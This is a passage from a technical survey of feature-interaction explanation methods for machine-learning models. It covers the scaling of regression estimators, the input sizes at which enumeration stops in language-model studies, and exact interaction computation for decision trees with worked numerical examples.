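A fit with all groups of size up to k has 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k) columns, including one for the constant v(none).

| Features | Columns up to pairs | Columns up to triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | about 167 million |

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many distinct model calls as columns, counting the calls on the empty and full inputs. Drawing the same coalition twice adds no information. Even with that many distinct calls or more, the regression can fail to determine the values, for example if two pairs of features are visible in exactly the same rows.

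Solving the regression takes time proportional to m·p² + p³, where m is the number of calls and p is the number of columns. For n features and interactions up to order k, p grows like n^k. Since m is at least p, the time grows like m·n^(2k). If the number of calls is fixed, doubling the number of features multiplies the time by about 16 for pairs and 64 for triples. If the number of calls has to grow in proportion to the number of columns, the factors become 64 and 512.

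For fast models, the table can become too large before the calls take too long. At 100 calls a second, the 166,751 calls for all triples of 100 features take about 28 minutes. But a table with that many rows and columns has 28 billion entries, or about 220 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Thies and colleagues also attribute KernelSHAP-IQ's poor scaling to the growing number of interaction terms.

### What goes wrong at small budgets

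When there are fewer distinct calls than columns, many different explanations fit the sample equally well. Suppose a method queries the three-feature game only on the empty input, the full input and the three single features. These five outputs fix the single-feature values at 2, 0 and 0 and require the three pair values to add up to 10. The pairs could be 10, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 10, or 100, −50 and −40. Many solvers break the tie by choosing the values with the smallest sum of squares, here about 3.3 for each pair, but these values give no information about which pair interacts.

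Making as many calls as there are columns removes the ambiguity but not the error. Suppose the method also queries features 1 and 2 together, and features 1 and 3 together. Only the output for features 2 and 3 together is now missing, and the seven outputs determine the coefficients of all seven columns.

| Calls used | Features 1, 2, 3 | Pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 1, −1, −1 | 7, 3, 3 |
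| 7, without features 2 and 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 6 |

The seven-call fit matches every queried output exactly, but it gives the largest value to {2,3}, which should tie for the smallest. The game has a three-way effect of 6 and the fit has no column for it, so the whole effect goes to the one pair that no other row constrains. The fit also predicts an output of 6 for the coalition {2,3}, where the model returns 0. A perfect fit to the sample is therefore no evidence of accuracy, but testing the explanation on coalitions left out of the fit would reveal the problem.

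When the model is deterministic, the "noise" that such a fit follows comes from interactions above order k. More calls help because they constrain each column's coefficient in several contexts, so these effects partly average out. If the model has no interactions above order k, any set of calls that determines every coefficient gives exact values.

### What a penalty changes

LASSO regression also works with fewer calls than columns. It minimises the squared error plus a constant α times the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and pulls the others towards zero. Tsai and colleagues used LASSO in their experiments, with α = 0.001 for the reviews and 0.000001 for the bank data.

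If only a few coefficients differ much from zero, the penalty can sometimes, but not always, identify them even when the sample doesn't give ordinary least squares a unique solution. In the five-call example, the penalty rules out pair values of 100, −50 and −40, but it is the same for 10, 0 and 0 as for three values of 10/3, because the absolute values add up to 10 in both cases.

A low-order explanation of a simple model can also have many nonzero coefficients. The earlier model that needs ten features together has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, but its order-2 Faith-Shap explanation has nonzero values for all ten features and all 45 of their pairs. The penalized regression then has to recover 55 modest values, and it has no column for the ten-way interaction that produces them.

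The method has to consider every column, whatever the budget. For all triples of 1,000 features, each model call adds a row of 167 million entries. A table of 10,000 calls would take about 200 gigabytes even at one bit per entry. Computing the entries only when needed saves memory but not computation. Regression on a few selected Fourier terms, rather than on interactions, avoids the full list of columns but needs a way to find those terms.

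### KernelSHAP-IQ: from regression to SII

The regression with pair columns gives Faith-Shap values, so SII requires a different one. KernelSHAP-IQ fits one order at a time, each time to whatever the previous orders leave unexplained:

1. Run KernelSHAP to estimate the Shapley values.
2. For each sampled coalition, subtract the Shapley values of its visible features from the output.
3. Fit the pair values to this remainder, using new columns and new weights.
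4. Subtract the fitted part and continue with triples if required.

A pair's new column has −1/2 in rows where exactly one of its features is visible, and 0 elsewhere. These entries come from the correction in order-2 k-SII, which subtracts half of a pair's SII value from each member's individual value. If only one feature is visible, the prediction includes one subtracted half, and if both are visible, the two halves cancel the pair's own SII value.

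The earlier model that outputs 1 only when all four features are visible shows the second fit at work.

| Visible features | Output | Sum of Shapley values | Remainder | Fit by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second fit gives very large weights to coalitions with one visible or one hidden feature. It cannot match both kinds, because a coalition and its complement split the same pairs and so get the same prediction. Its best prediction for both is −0.5, the average of −0.25 and −0.75. In each such coalition, three pairs have exactly one visible feature, so each pair must have a value of 1/3, which is its SII value.

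Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact SII values for pairs when there are at least four features and the fit uses every coalition. Together with the proof for single features, this proof covers orders 1 and 2. For a higher order k, they offer conjectures for inputs with at least 2k features, supported by numerical tests. The order-3 version also has to apply the known SII weights directly to coalitions with fewer than three visible or fewer than three hidden features, and use regression for the rest.

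They also describe a simpler variant that fits all orders at once with the KernelSHAP weights. They call it inconsistent because its interaction values do not converge to SII. Its columns are a rearrangement of the Faith-Shap columns, so when given all coalitions it returns Faith-Shap's pair values. In the four-feature model, it returns 3/10 instead of 1/3.

### How KernelSHAP-IQ compares with sampling

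The experiments compared both variants with permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on squared error and on how many of the ten largest interactions each method found. The real models had between 8 and 16 features, few enough to compute exact values from all coalitions. Synthetic models with 20 and 40 features had known SII values.

| Test | Features | Result for SII |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, neural network | 8 | both variants clearly better than all three sampling methods for pairs |
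| Bike rentals, boosted trees | 12 | both variants clearly better than all three sampling methods for pairs |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ best for pairs; KernelSHAP-IQ better for triples |
| Synthetic model | 20 | inconsistent variant especially accurate for pairs at small budgets |

The result for triples is useful evidence because it depends on the unproved conjecture. The result for the inconsistent variant suggests that at small budgets a slightly wrong target can matter less than estimation error. The same happened when SHAP-IQ left out its random sample.

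These sizes are favourable to regression, however. With 14 features, the regression has only 106 columns up to pairs and 470 up to triples, so a few thousand calls provide many more equations than unknowns. Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that in the order-by-order procedure, poor estimates for single features and pairs can spoil the estimates for larger groups, which is most likely when the budget is small.

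### PolySHAP: including only some interactions

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses interaction columns to improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values. It fits a polynomial and divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members. When the polynomial includes all groups up to order k, its coefficients are the order-k Faith-Shap values. If the budget is too small to include every group of the next order, PolySHAP can include only some of them, such as half the triples in addition to all the pairs.

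If the fit uses every coalition, splitting each group's value equally among its features gives exact Shapley values, whichever groups the fit includes. The interaction values depend on which groups are included, so they can be misleading when some are left out. In the three-feature game, a fit with only the pair {1,2} gives the features 1, −1 and 2, and the pair 10. Splitting the 10 equally gives the correct Shapley values of 6, 4 and 2, but the pair's value was 7 when the fit included all three pairs.

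PolySHAP also has a guarantee about the budget when coalitions are sampled by leverage scores, which measure how strongly each coalition can influence the fit. For a chosen tolerance and failure probability, slightly more calls than a fixed multiple of the number of columns are enough to bring the weighted squared error close to the best possible. The multiple can be large, and the guarantee covers the overall fit, not each interaction separately.

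The experiments covered 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features and used up to 20,000 calls. The table gives the mean squared error of the Shapley values on four of these tasks, relative to KernelSHAP. All the regression fits used paired sampling.

| Task | Features | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Half the triples added | All triples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 5.7 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
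| Property prices | 15 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.0005 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.3 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 1.1 | 1 | too many columns | too many columns |

The table has no separate entry for fits up to pairs because they have the same errors as KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with paired sampling, adding all the pair columns leaves the estimated Shapley values unchanged, provided the sample is large enough to determine the columns' coefficients. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's result from models without interactions above order 2 to all models. Pair columns are still needed to estimate the pair interactions themselves.

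Adding triples greatly reduced the error on the property data, probably because they captured almost everything the model did. On the film reviews, adding all of them gave a larger error than adding half. In the breast-cancer test, which used 4,749 calls, adding half the triples increased the error, but adding all 4,060 reduced it, even though the fit then had almost as many columns as calls. The error therefore depends on both the ratio of calls to columns and how much of the model's behaviour the missing columns would have explained.

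With 60 features, a regression that includes all interactions up to triples has 36,051 columns, more than the largest budget in these experiments. In the tests with 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a small share of the triples, and its gains were modest.

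## The input sizes at which enumeration stops

Sampling and regression methods usually enumerate every group of features up to order k and estimate each one separately. Two 2025 papers on language models put the limit of enumeration at about 20 features, but that figure mostly reflects the size of the usual test cases. In practice the limit can be below 16 features or above 60, depending on the order, the budget, the estimator and the time allowed.

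### Where the figure of 20 comes from

Kang and colleagues wrote that interaction indices scale only to inputs of about 20 features. Their reasons were that the shapiq benchmark uses data sets with no more than 20 features and that the SHAP-IQ framework can handle at most about 20. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim about SHAP-IQ in *ProxySPEX*, but the two papers come from largely the same team, so the second is not independent confirmation.

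The claim about SHAP-IQ is too strong. The SHAP-IQ paper also tests the method on a synthetic model with 30 features, and nothing in the method limits it to 20. Its accuracy declines gradually as the number of features grows.

Muschalik and colleagues list 100 test games. Of these, 84 have between 8 and 16 features. The other 16 have 30 or 50 features, but all of them are synthetic.

| Test games in shapiq | Features |
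|---|---|
| House prices | 8 |
| Bike rentals | 12 |
| Census data | 14 |
| Film reviews | 14 |
| Photographs | 9, 14 or 16 |
| Valuing training data or choosing models for an ensemble | 10 to 15 |
| Decision trees on synthetic data | 30 |
| Sums of randomly chosen interactions | 15, 30 or 50 |

The real-data games stop at 16 players because the benchmark has to compare estimates with exact values. Muschalik and colleagues considered evaluating every coalition in larger games to take too much computation, so for those they used models whose exact interactions follow from a formula. The 16-player limit therefore reflects the computation needed to check an estimate, and estimation itself can still work on much larger inputs.

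Thies and colleagues went somewhat further in 2026, evaluating all coalitions for games of up to 25 features. A 25-feature game takes 33.6 million model calls, or almost four days at 100 calls a second, compared with 11 minutes for 16 features. For most of their larger games, they also relied on models with known formulas.

### Which orders ran at which lengths

The experiments by Kang and colleagues give more direct evidence, because they ran enumeration methods on progressively longer texts until the methods became impractical. They used three tasks:

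- **Film reviews:** The features are words, and DistilBERT scores the sentiment. There were 160 reviews in eight length groups, from 8 words to about 2,000.
- **DROP:** This reading test requires operations such as counting and sorting. The features are the words of a paragraph.
- **HotpotQA:** Each question requires information from several Wikipedia articles. The features are whole sentences.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answered the questions in DROP and HotpotQA. The budget rose from 16,128 calls for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest.

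The score is the faithfulness R², measured on 10,000 random masks per input. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output, and negative for worse ones. Each cell below lists the scores for orders 2, 3 and 4, with a dash where Kang and colleagues report no result.

| Task | Features | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
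| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.81, 0.92 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.93, 0.98, – | 0.89, 0.95, – | 0.46, −710.85, – |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.90, –, – | 0.82, –, – | −0.30, –, – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.53, –, – | 0.17, –, – | –, –, – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.63, 0.77, 0.84 | −19.14, −2.33, 0.73 | –, –, – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.66, 0.72, – | −2.28, 0.40, – | –, –, – |
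| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.59, –, – | 0.32, –, – | –, –, – |

Kang and colleagues enumerated order-4 interactions only for inputs with 8 to 15 features, order-3 interactions for up to 31 features and order-2 interactions for up to 63. They report no enumerated interactions for inputs with 64 or more features. Order-2 explanations of reviews with 32 to 63 words still predicted the model's outputs on masked reviews well, though these reviews exceed the supposed limit of 20.

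The order-4 results are of limited use because, among the inputs for which order 4 ran, estimation saved calls only for those with 15 features, which have 32,768 coalitions. For every input of up to 14 features, evaluating all coalitions would have taken fewer calls than the budget allowed and given exact values of every order. An input with 14 features, for example, has 16,384 coalitions, and its budget was 21,504 calls.

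The scores also favour Faith-Banzhaf because the test masks hide each feature with probability one half, which matches Faith-Banzhaf's weighting but not Faith-Shap's. Faith-Shap's score of −19.14 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs probably reflects this mismatch, since the budget was large enough to cover every coalition for most of those inputs.

### Why the runs stopped

Kang and colleagues attribute the missing results to the growing amount of computation required, but they give a time limit only for the Shapley-Taylor index, which did not finish within thirty minutes on DROP or HotpotQA. It did run on film reviews with as many features as the HotpotQA inputs, so it probably timed out because Llama-3.2-3B is slower than DistilBERT. Finishing 16,128 model calls in thirty minutes requires about nine calls a second, even if no other computation takes any time.

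The regression methods may have failed on longer inputs because the fit had more columns than the budget had calls. A fit up to order 4 has 1,941 columns for 15 features but 36,457 for 31, and the budget for 31 features was 21,504 calls. The columns outnumber the calls from 28 features on at order 4, and from 55 features on at order 3, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Kang and colleagues used a penalty for Faith-Banzhaf, but a penalty cannot supply the missing information. Shorter inputs in the same length groups had enough calls, so computing time was the more likely obstacle for them.

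For pairs, however, the budget of 31,488 calls was enough, since a fit up to order 2 with 127 features has 8,129 columns. Solving that regression takes about two trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, but repeating it for many inputs and several penalty settings takes longer. The stop at 63 features therefore seems to have been a decision about computing time.

Kang and colleagues similarly concede in an appendix that enumeration is feasible when the input is not too long and the interactions are small. They suggest that a refined version of their method would choose between enumeration and a search according to the input. When enumeration is feasible, they fit a penalised regression to the Fourier coefficients (the weights of parity functions) of all groups up to a fixed order. They report that this usually predicts outputs better than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap.

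Smaller budgets lower the limit. Kang and colleagues also tried budgets one sixteenth as large, such as 1,344 calls for 12 to 36 features, and found that fits of order 3 and 4 often had too few calls to work well. A fit up to order 3 has 697 columns for 16 features and 4,992 for 31, so 31 features are easy for ordinary least squares with 21,504 calls but impossible with 1,344.

The Shapley-Taylor score of −710.85 came from a run that finished. It means that the squared error was about 712 times the variance of the model's outputs. On the same reviews, Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.98 at the same order, so neither the length nor the order was the problem. Kang and colleagues do not explain the result, but at least three things could contribute:

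- The index is a poor fit for this test. Its values for single words and pairs come from nearly empty sentences, while the test hides about half the words.
- Sampling errors add up. Kang and colleagues estimated this index with SVARM-IQ, which does not fit the values jointly to the outputs. When 15 of 31 words are visible, the prediction adds up 455 triple values, each with its own error.
- The score is an average over at most 20 reviews, so one or two very bad explanations could dominate it.

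### Pairs beyond 63 features

Thies and colleagues estimated pair interactions for inputs with 60 to 72 features. They explained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, using image patches and caption words as features. They compared several methods, including an existing regression for a Banzhaf-type index of order 2, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. A full fit with 72 features has 2,629 columns, so the larger runs had far more calls than columns. The regression was less accurate than their own method, which fits a tree model, but took about a tenth of the computing time of the two slowest methods.

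Butler and colleagues worked with similar inputs, images and captions with 60 to 85 features in total, but left out every enumeration method because they considered such methods infeasible at their input sizes. Their reason is convincing for their longest texts. With 512 words, an order-2 regression (up to pairs) has 131,329 columns, and their largest budget for such a text was 36,864 calls. But with 85 features the regression has 3,656 columns, and the largest budget was about 4,360 calls, so it could have run. It would probably have been inaccurate with so few spare calls.

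The table lists the limits in these studies and their causes. Where a study gives no cause, the last column is based on the column counts above.

| Calculation | Features reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, Muschalik and colleagues | 16 | number of model calls |
| Exact values, Thies and colleagues | 25 | number of model calls |
| Regression of order 4, Kang and colleagues | 15 | too few calls from 28 features, probably computing time before that |
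| Regression of order 3, Kang and colleagues | 31 | too few calls from 55 features, probably computing time before that |
| Regression of order 2, Kang and colleagues | 63 | probably computing time |
| Shapley-Taylor on Llama-3.2-3B, Kang and colleagues | none | time limit of thirty minutes |
| Shapley-Taylor of order 3 on reviews, Kang and colleagues | 15 with a useful score | accuracy of the index or its estimator |
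| Regression of order 2 on CLIP, Thies and colleagues | 72 | no limit reached |

The input size at which enumeration stops depends on what is being computed. A limit of 20 is reasonable for exact values and roughly right for order-4 interactions with a budget of about 20,000 calls, but for pairs the limit is at least 60.

### Planning an explanation of a 300-word prompt

To compute pair interactions in a 300-word prompt, one can choose words, phrases or sentences as features. In the table, phrases have six words and sentences have 20. The last column gives the minimum number of calls for ordinary least squares with all pairs.

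| Unit | Features | Pairs | Calls for exact values | Minimum calls for regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 44,850 | about 2 · 10^90 | 45,151 |
| Phrases | 50 | 1,225 | about 10^15 | 1,276 |
| Sentences | 15 | 105 | 32,768 | 121 |

The exact calculation for sentences takes fewer calls than the smallest possible regression for words. At ten calls a second, it finishes in about 55 minutes and gives the interactions of every order, not only the pairs. The regression takes at least 75 minutes of model calls, and its table of 45,151 rows and columns fills about 16 gigabytes. With only as many calls as unknowns, it would also be vulnerable to the errors described earlier for fits that match every sampled output. Sampling does not reduce the number of calls. For SHAP-IQ with 300 features, the variance bound of Thies and colleagues implies about 63,000 calls for a standard deviation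 of 0.1, if no output exceeds 1.

Approximating the values for sentences takes far fewer than 32,768 calls. In the tests by Tsai and colleagues described earlier, regression needed 887 calls to estimate the pair values accurately for film reviews of 15 words. A prompt with 15 sentences has the same number of features, but the number of calls also depends on how the model responds to them.

### What larger units hide

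Merging inputs into one larger feature hides every interaction between them. In the earlier example with invented scores, "never" and "fails" each lower the sentiment score, but together they raise it by 4. If the two words form one feature, that feature has an effect of 4 and no interaction. The explanation is correct, but it no longer shows that one word reverses the other.

The Möbius coefficient of a pair of sentences is the sum of the coefficients of all groups of words that include at least one word from each sentence and none from elsewhere. It can therefore include an interaction among ten words, which a word-level explanation of order 2 or 3 would not list separately. So with larger units such as sentences, a low-order explanation covers more of what the model does.

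The disadvantage is that effects can cancel. If one pair of words across the two sentences has a coefficient of 5, another has −5, and there are no other interactions between the sentences, the coefficient for the two sentences is zero. The sentences then appear independent although their words interact strongly.

Merging features into larger units can also change the Shapley values of the unmerged features. In the three-feature game, the Shapley values are 6, 4 and 2. If features 2 and 3 are merged, the merged feature adds nothing on its own, feature 1 alone yields 2, and both together yield 12. Feature 1's Shapley value rises to 7, and the merged feature gets 5, compared with a total of 6 for features 2 and 3 before. The values change because the effect that needs all three original features is now split two ways instead of three. Shapley values from explanations with different units are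 therefore not directly comparable.

One compromise is to start with sentences and then examine the words only in those that matter. Two interacting sentences of 20 words each have 40 words in total, which form 780 pairs, and a regression needs at least 821 calls. If the rest of the prompt stays visible, the result describes how the words interact in that context. Kang and colleagues mention two earlier methods that refine text in this way, from paragraphs down to words, though neither computes interactions explicitly. The approach can miss effects that cancel out, because it skips any pair of sentences whose interaction appears to be zero.

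### How recent studies choose their units

Studies of language models usually choose units to suit the task. Kang and colleagues used words as features for film reviews and for DROP, where a single number can decide the answer. They used sentences for HotpotQA, where the question is which facts the model combined, so their HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences are much longer than reviews of 64 to 127 words. For a photograph of a dog with a basketball, they used a grid of 48 patches and blurred the hidden ones. Butler and colleagues also used training images and attention heads, which are components inside a language model, as features.

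*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lets the user divide a prompt into tokens, sentences or concepts. It computes values only for single features, but two of its techniques also affect the number of calls needed for interactions. The first is a cache that stores the output for each coalition and reuses it. This saves calls and keeps the values consistent when the model samples its answers at random. Without the cache, the same coalition can produce two different outputs in one calculation, and the values may no longer add up to the total.

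Their other method is a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while everything outside the window stays visible. With a window of five words and a cache, a 300-word prompt takes 4,752 calls. The number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but roughly doubles with each word added to the window. Naudot and colleagues prove that the resulting values can violate efficiency and symmetry. A more serious problem for interactions is that a five-word window never hides two words more than four positions apart at the same time, so the method cannot measure the interaction between them.

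Other researchers choose units so large that they can evaluate every coalition. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studied language-model agents built from five optional components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a feature, so there are only 32 coalitions, and Liu ran all of them on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning had −0.029. Across ten runs, an agent with tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for an agent with all five components. The score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

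Evaluating all coalitions removes sampling error, but not the noise in each output. Liu found a Möbius coefficient of 0.175 for a group of three components that includes tool use, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. The coefficient is a signed sum of eight measured scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is almost three times that of a single score. Liu treats the result as exploratory for this reason.

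The same noise limits how well a regression can estimate effects from the 32 scores. A model with only single-component effects explained 91.6% of their variance, and adding all ten pairs raised this to 93.7%. But when Liu left out one configuration at a time and predicted its score from the others, adding the pairs lowered the R² from 0.87 to 0.75. Repeating the measurements would reduce the noise, but each repetition requires running all 32 configurations again, and each additional component doubles that number.

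## Exact interactions when the model's structure is known

A method that can only call a model must evaluate every coalition to get exact values, but one that can read the model's formula can sometimes skip most of them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists model families with exact methods for Shapley values, including decision trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. For trees and some graph neural networks, exact methods can also compute interactions of any order. In both cases, the model's output is a sum of parts that each depend on a limited set of features.

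### One leaf of a decision tree

Each split in a decision tree tests one feature, for example whether age is below 55, and leads either to another split or to a leaf, which holds an output. We can treat each leaf as a small model that returns the leaf's value if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. This small model depends only on the features tested on the path to the leaf. The tree is the sum of these small models, and the raw score of an ensemble such as XGBoost is a sum over many trees.

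SII is linear, so an ensemble's SII values are the sums of the values for its leaves. Features off a leaf's path are dummies for that leaf, and leaving them out doesn't change the other features' values. A leaf with eight features on its path therefore involves 2^8 = 256 coalitions, whether the model has 20 features or 1,000.

Suppose a leaf outputs c when features 1 and 2 are visible and feature 3 is masked.

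| Group | Möbius coefficient | SII |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c/6 |
| 2 | 0 | c/6 |
| 3 | 0 | −c/3 |
| 1 and 2 | c | c/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −c/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −c/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −c | −c |

The leaf contributes c when features 1 and 2 are visible and feature 3 is hidden, so the pair {1,2} has a coefficient of c and the triple has −c. SII adds half of the triple's coefficient to each pair, which gives {1,2} a value of c − c/2 = c/2 and the other two pairs −c/2. The Shapley values are c/2 − c/3 = c/6 for features 1 and 2, and −c/3 for feature 3. These three Shapley values add up to zero because the full input doesn't reach this leaf.

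In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) show how an ordinary leaf turns into conditions of this kind. Their example explains a prediction for a 35-year-old with a sugar level of 60 and a cholesterol level of 200. Hidden features take baseline values of 60 for age, 80 for sugar and 180 for cholesterol. One leaf, with value 4, requires an age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210.

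The person's age passes the test but the baseline age fails, so age must be visible. The person's sugar fails its test but the baseline sugar passes, so sugar must be hidden. Cholesterol passes either way, so it has no effect. The leaf therefore outputs 4 when age is visible and sugar is hidden, which gives Shapley values of 2 for age and −2 for sugar, and an SII value of −4 for the pair. If the person's value and the baseline both failed some test, no coalition could reach the leaf, and the method could ignore the leaf.

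### A formula for every leaf

A leaf that needs many features to be hidden has many Möbius coefficients. If ℓ features must be hidden, there are 2^ℓ nonzero coefficients, each c or −c, because every subset of those ℓ features forms a group with the features that must be visible. A closed formula avoids listing them. For a group S whose members are all among the leaf's conditions, the leaf contributes

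c · (−1)^u · a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

to the SII value of S. Here u is the number of members of S that must be hidden, a is the number of other features that must be visible, and b is the number of other features that must be hidden.

The fraction is the probability that, when S is merged into one player and the players arrive in random order, the a features that must be visible all arrive before S and the b features that must be hidden all arrive after it. In any other order, the discrete derivative of S is zero. For the pair {1,3} in the table, u = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, so the contribution is −c/2.

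Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published this result for SII in 2023, and Thies and colleagues generalised it to other indices that are weighted sums of Möbius coefficients. If an index gives weight q(t) to the coefficient of a group of size t that contains S, the leaf contributes

c · Σ (−1)^(i + u) · C(ℓ − u, i) · q(r + u + i), for i from 0 to ℓ − u,

where r is the number of features that must be visible. Each term collects all the coefficients of one group size, so the sum has at most ℓ + 1 terms instead of 2^ℓ. For the Banzhaf interaction index it shortens to c · (−1)^u / 2^(r + ℓ − s), where s is the size of S. The general formula also covers Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap.

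The algorithm computes one interaction by going through the leaves once and adding up their contributions, so the time per interaction is linear in the number of nodes in the tree. The total time is the time per interaction multiplied by the number of interactions.

When a tree model has many features, most interactions are zero and need no calculation, because a group of features can have a nonzero interaction only if they all appear on one path from the root to a leaf. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 questions, and only 258 pairs of questions share a path, so an ensemble of 100 such trees has at most 25,800 nonzero pair interactions. With 1,776 features there are about 1.58 million pairs, so at least 98% of them are exactly zero. Thies and colleagues used the leaf formula to compute exact interactions for tree models with up to 1,776 features, which gave them correct values to check estimates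 against.

### Two treatments of absent features

The leaf formula depends on which features must be visible and which must be hidden, and a single baseline determines both. The interventional treatment usually replaces the single baseline with a background data set. It fills in the hidden features from each background row and averages the outputs. By linearity, the index is the average of the indices computed for each row. Thies and colleagues used 50 background rows.

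A simple implementation repeats the work for every combination of an explained input and a background row. Nadel and Wettenstein's method, Woodelf, processes the inputs and background rows separately, so its running time grows with the sum of the two sets' sizes instead of their product. It computed single-feature Shapley values for 3 million inputs with 127 features and 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. Woodelf also computes pair interactions, which this timing doesn't include.

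The path-dependent treatment uses no background data. When a question in the tree concerns a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The tree already stores these shares, so the calculation is fast. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes this treatment as the most widely used variant, but notes that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

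A small example shows how large the difference can be. Two trees both output 1 if A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, but one tests A first and the other tests B first. Of ten training rows, four have both A and B true, four have neither, one has only A and one has only B. When we explain an input in which both are true, every treatment gives an output of 0.4 with both features hidden and 1 with both visible.

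| Treatment | Output with only A visible | Output with only B visible | Shapley values of A and B | SII of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Path-dependent, A asked first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Path-dependent, B asked first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Conditional expectation, either tree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.2 |

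A and B are symmetric in both the data and the function, yet the path-dependent treatment gives three times as much credit to whichever feature the tree splits on first. The size of the interaction also depends on the treatment, and its sign changes under the conditional expectation. All these values are exact. For explaining what the function itself does, the interventional treatment seems easier to defend, because its values don't depend on how the tree is arranged.

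### TreeSHAP-IQ

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computed pair interactions for trees by applying the recursive axiom to ordinary SHAP values. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP-IQ in *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024). It uses the path-dependent treatment and computes interactions of any order in a single pass through the tree.

The method relies on the fact that a leaf's path-dependent output is a product. Take the leaf with value 4 again, and suppose that half the training rows go each way at each of its three questions. With everything hidden, the leaf contributes 4 · 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.5. Revealing age replaces a factor of 1/2 with 1, which multiplies the output by 2. Revealing cholesterol also multiplies it by 2, while revealing sugar, which fails its test, multiplies it by 0. TreeSHAP-IQ stores these multipliers in a polynomial:

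(2 + y) · (0 + y) · (2 + y) = y³ + 4y² + 4y.

The coefficient of y³ is the multiplier when no features are visible. The coefficient of y² is the sum of the multipliers for the three one-feature coalitions, 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the coefficient of y is the same sum for the three two-feature coalitions. The constant term, which corresponds to the full input, is zero because the full input doesn't reach the leaf. These totals are enough because SII weights depend only on the sizes of the coalition and the group. With 20 features on a path, 21 coefficients replace about a million coalitions.

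To compute the SII of age and sugar, the method divides out their two factors, leaving 2 + y. The coefficients 1 and 2 are the multipliers with cholesterol hidden and visible, and they average 1.5. The discrete derivative gives a factor of (2 − 1) · (0 − 1) = −1, so the leaf contributes 0.5 · 1.5 · (−1) = −0.75. With the single baseline used earlier, the same leaf contributed −4.

TreeSHAP-IQ does not repeat this for each leaf separately. As it moves through the tree, it adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch and updates every interaction that includes the feature at that branch. With n features there are C(n − 1, s − 1) such interactions of order s. For each explained input, the time is therefore at most proportional to

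(number of leaves) · (maximum depth) · C(n − 1, s − 1).

The last factor is 19 for pairs and 171 for triples among 20 features. Memory grows with the square of the depth times C(n, s), the number of interactions.

Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets with 8 to 20 features. It was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on the German Credit data, which has 20 features, but no faster on Californian house prices, which has eight. For one credit applicant, they computed k-SII values up to order 7, covering 137,979 groups of features. The interactions were small by order 5 and almost vanished at orders 6 and 7. This example shows that an exact calculation can reveal which orders matter, but a single prediction is little evidence of how quickly interactions shrink in general.

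TreeSHAP-IQ needs the weights that an index gives to discrete derivatives. For Faith-Shap, those weights are known only at the top order, so TreeSHAP-IQ cannot compute Faith-Shap's lower-order values. The leaf formula of Thies and colleagues can compute them because it uses Möbius coefficients instead.

For wide tables, the factor C(n − 1, s − 1) is wasteful because a path usually contains only a few of the features. Quadrature-TreeSHAP replaces this factor with one that depends on d, the largest number of distinct features on any path. It does so by treating SII as an average over a visibility probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For age and sugar in the example, the leaf's contribution at a given p is −0.5 · (1 + p), which again averages to −0.75 over all p.

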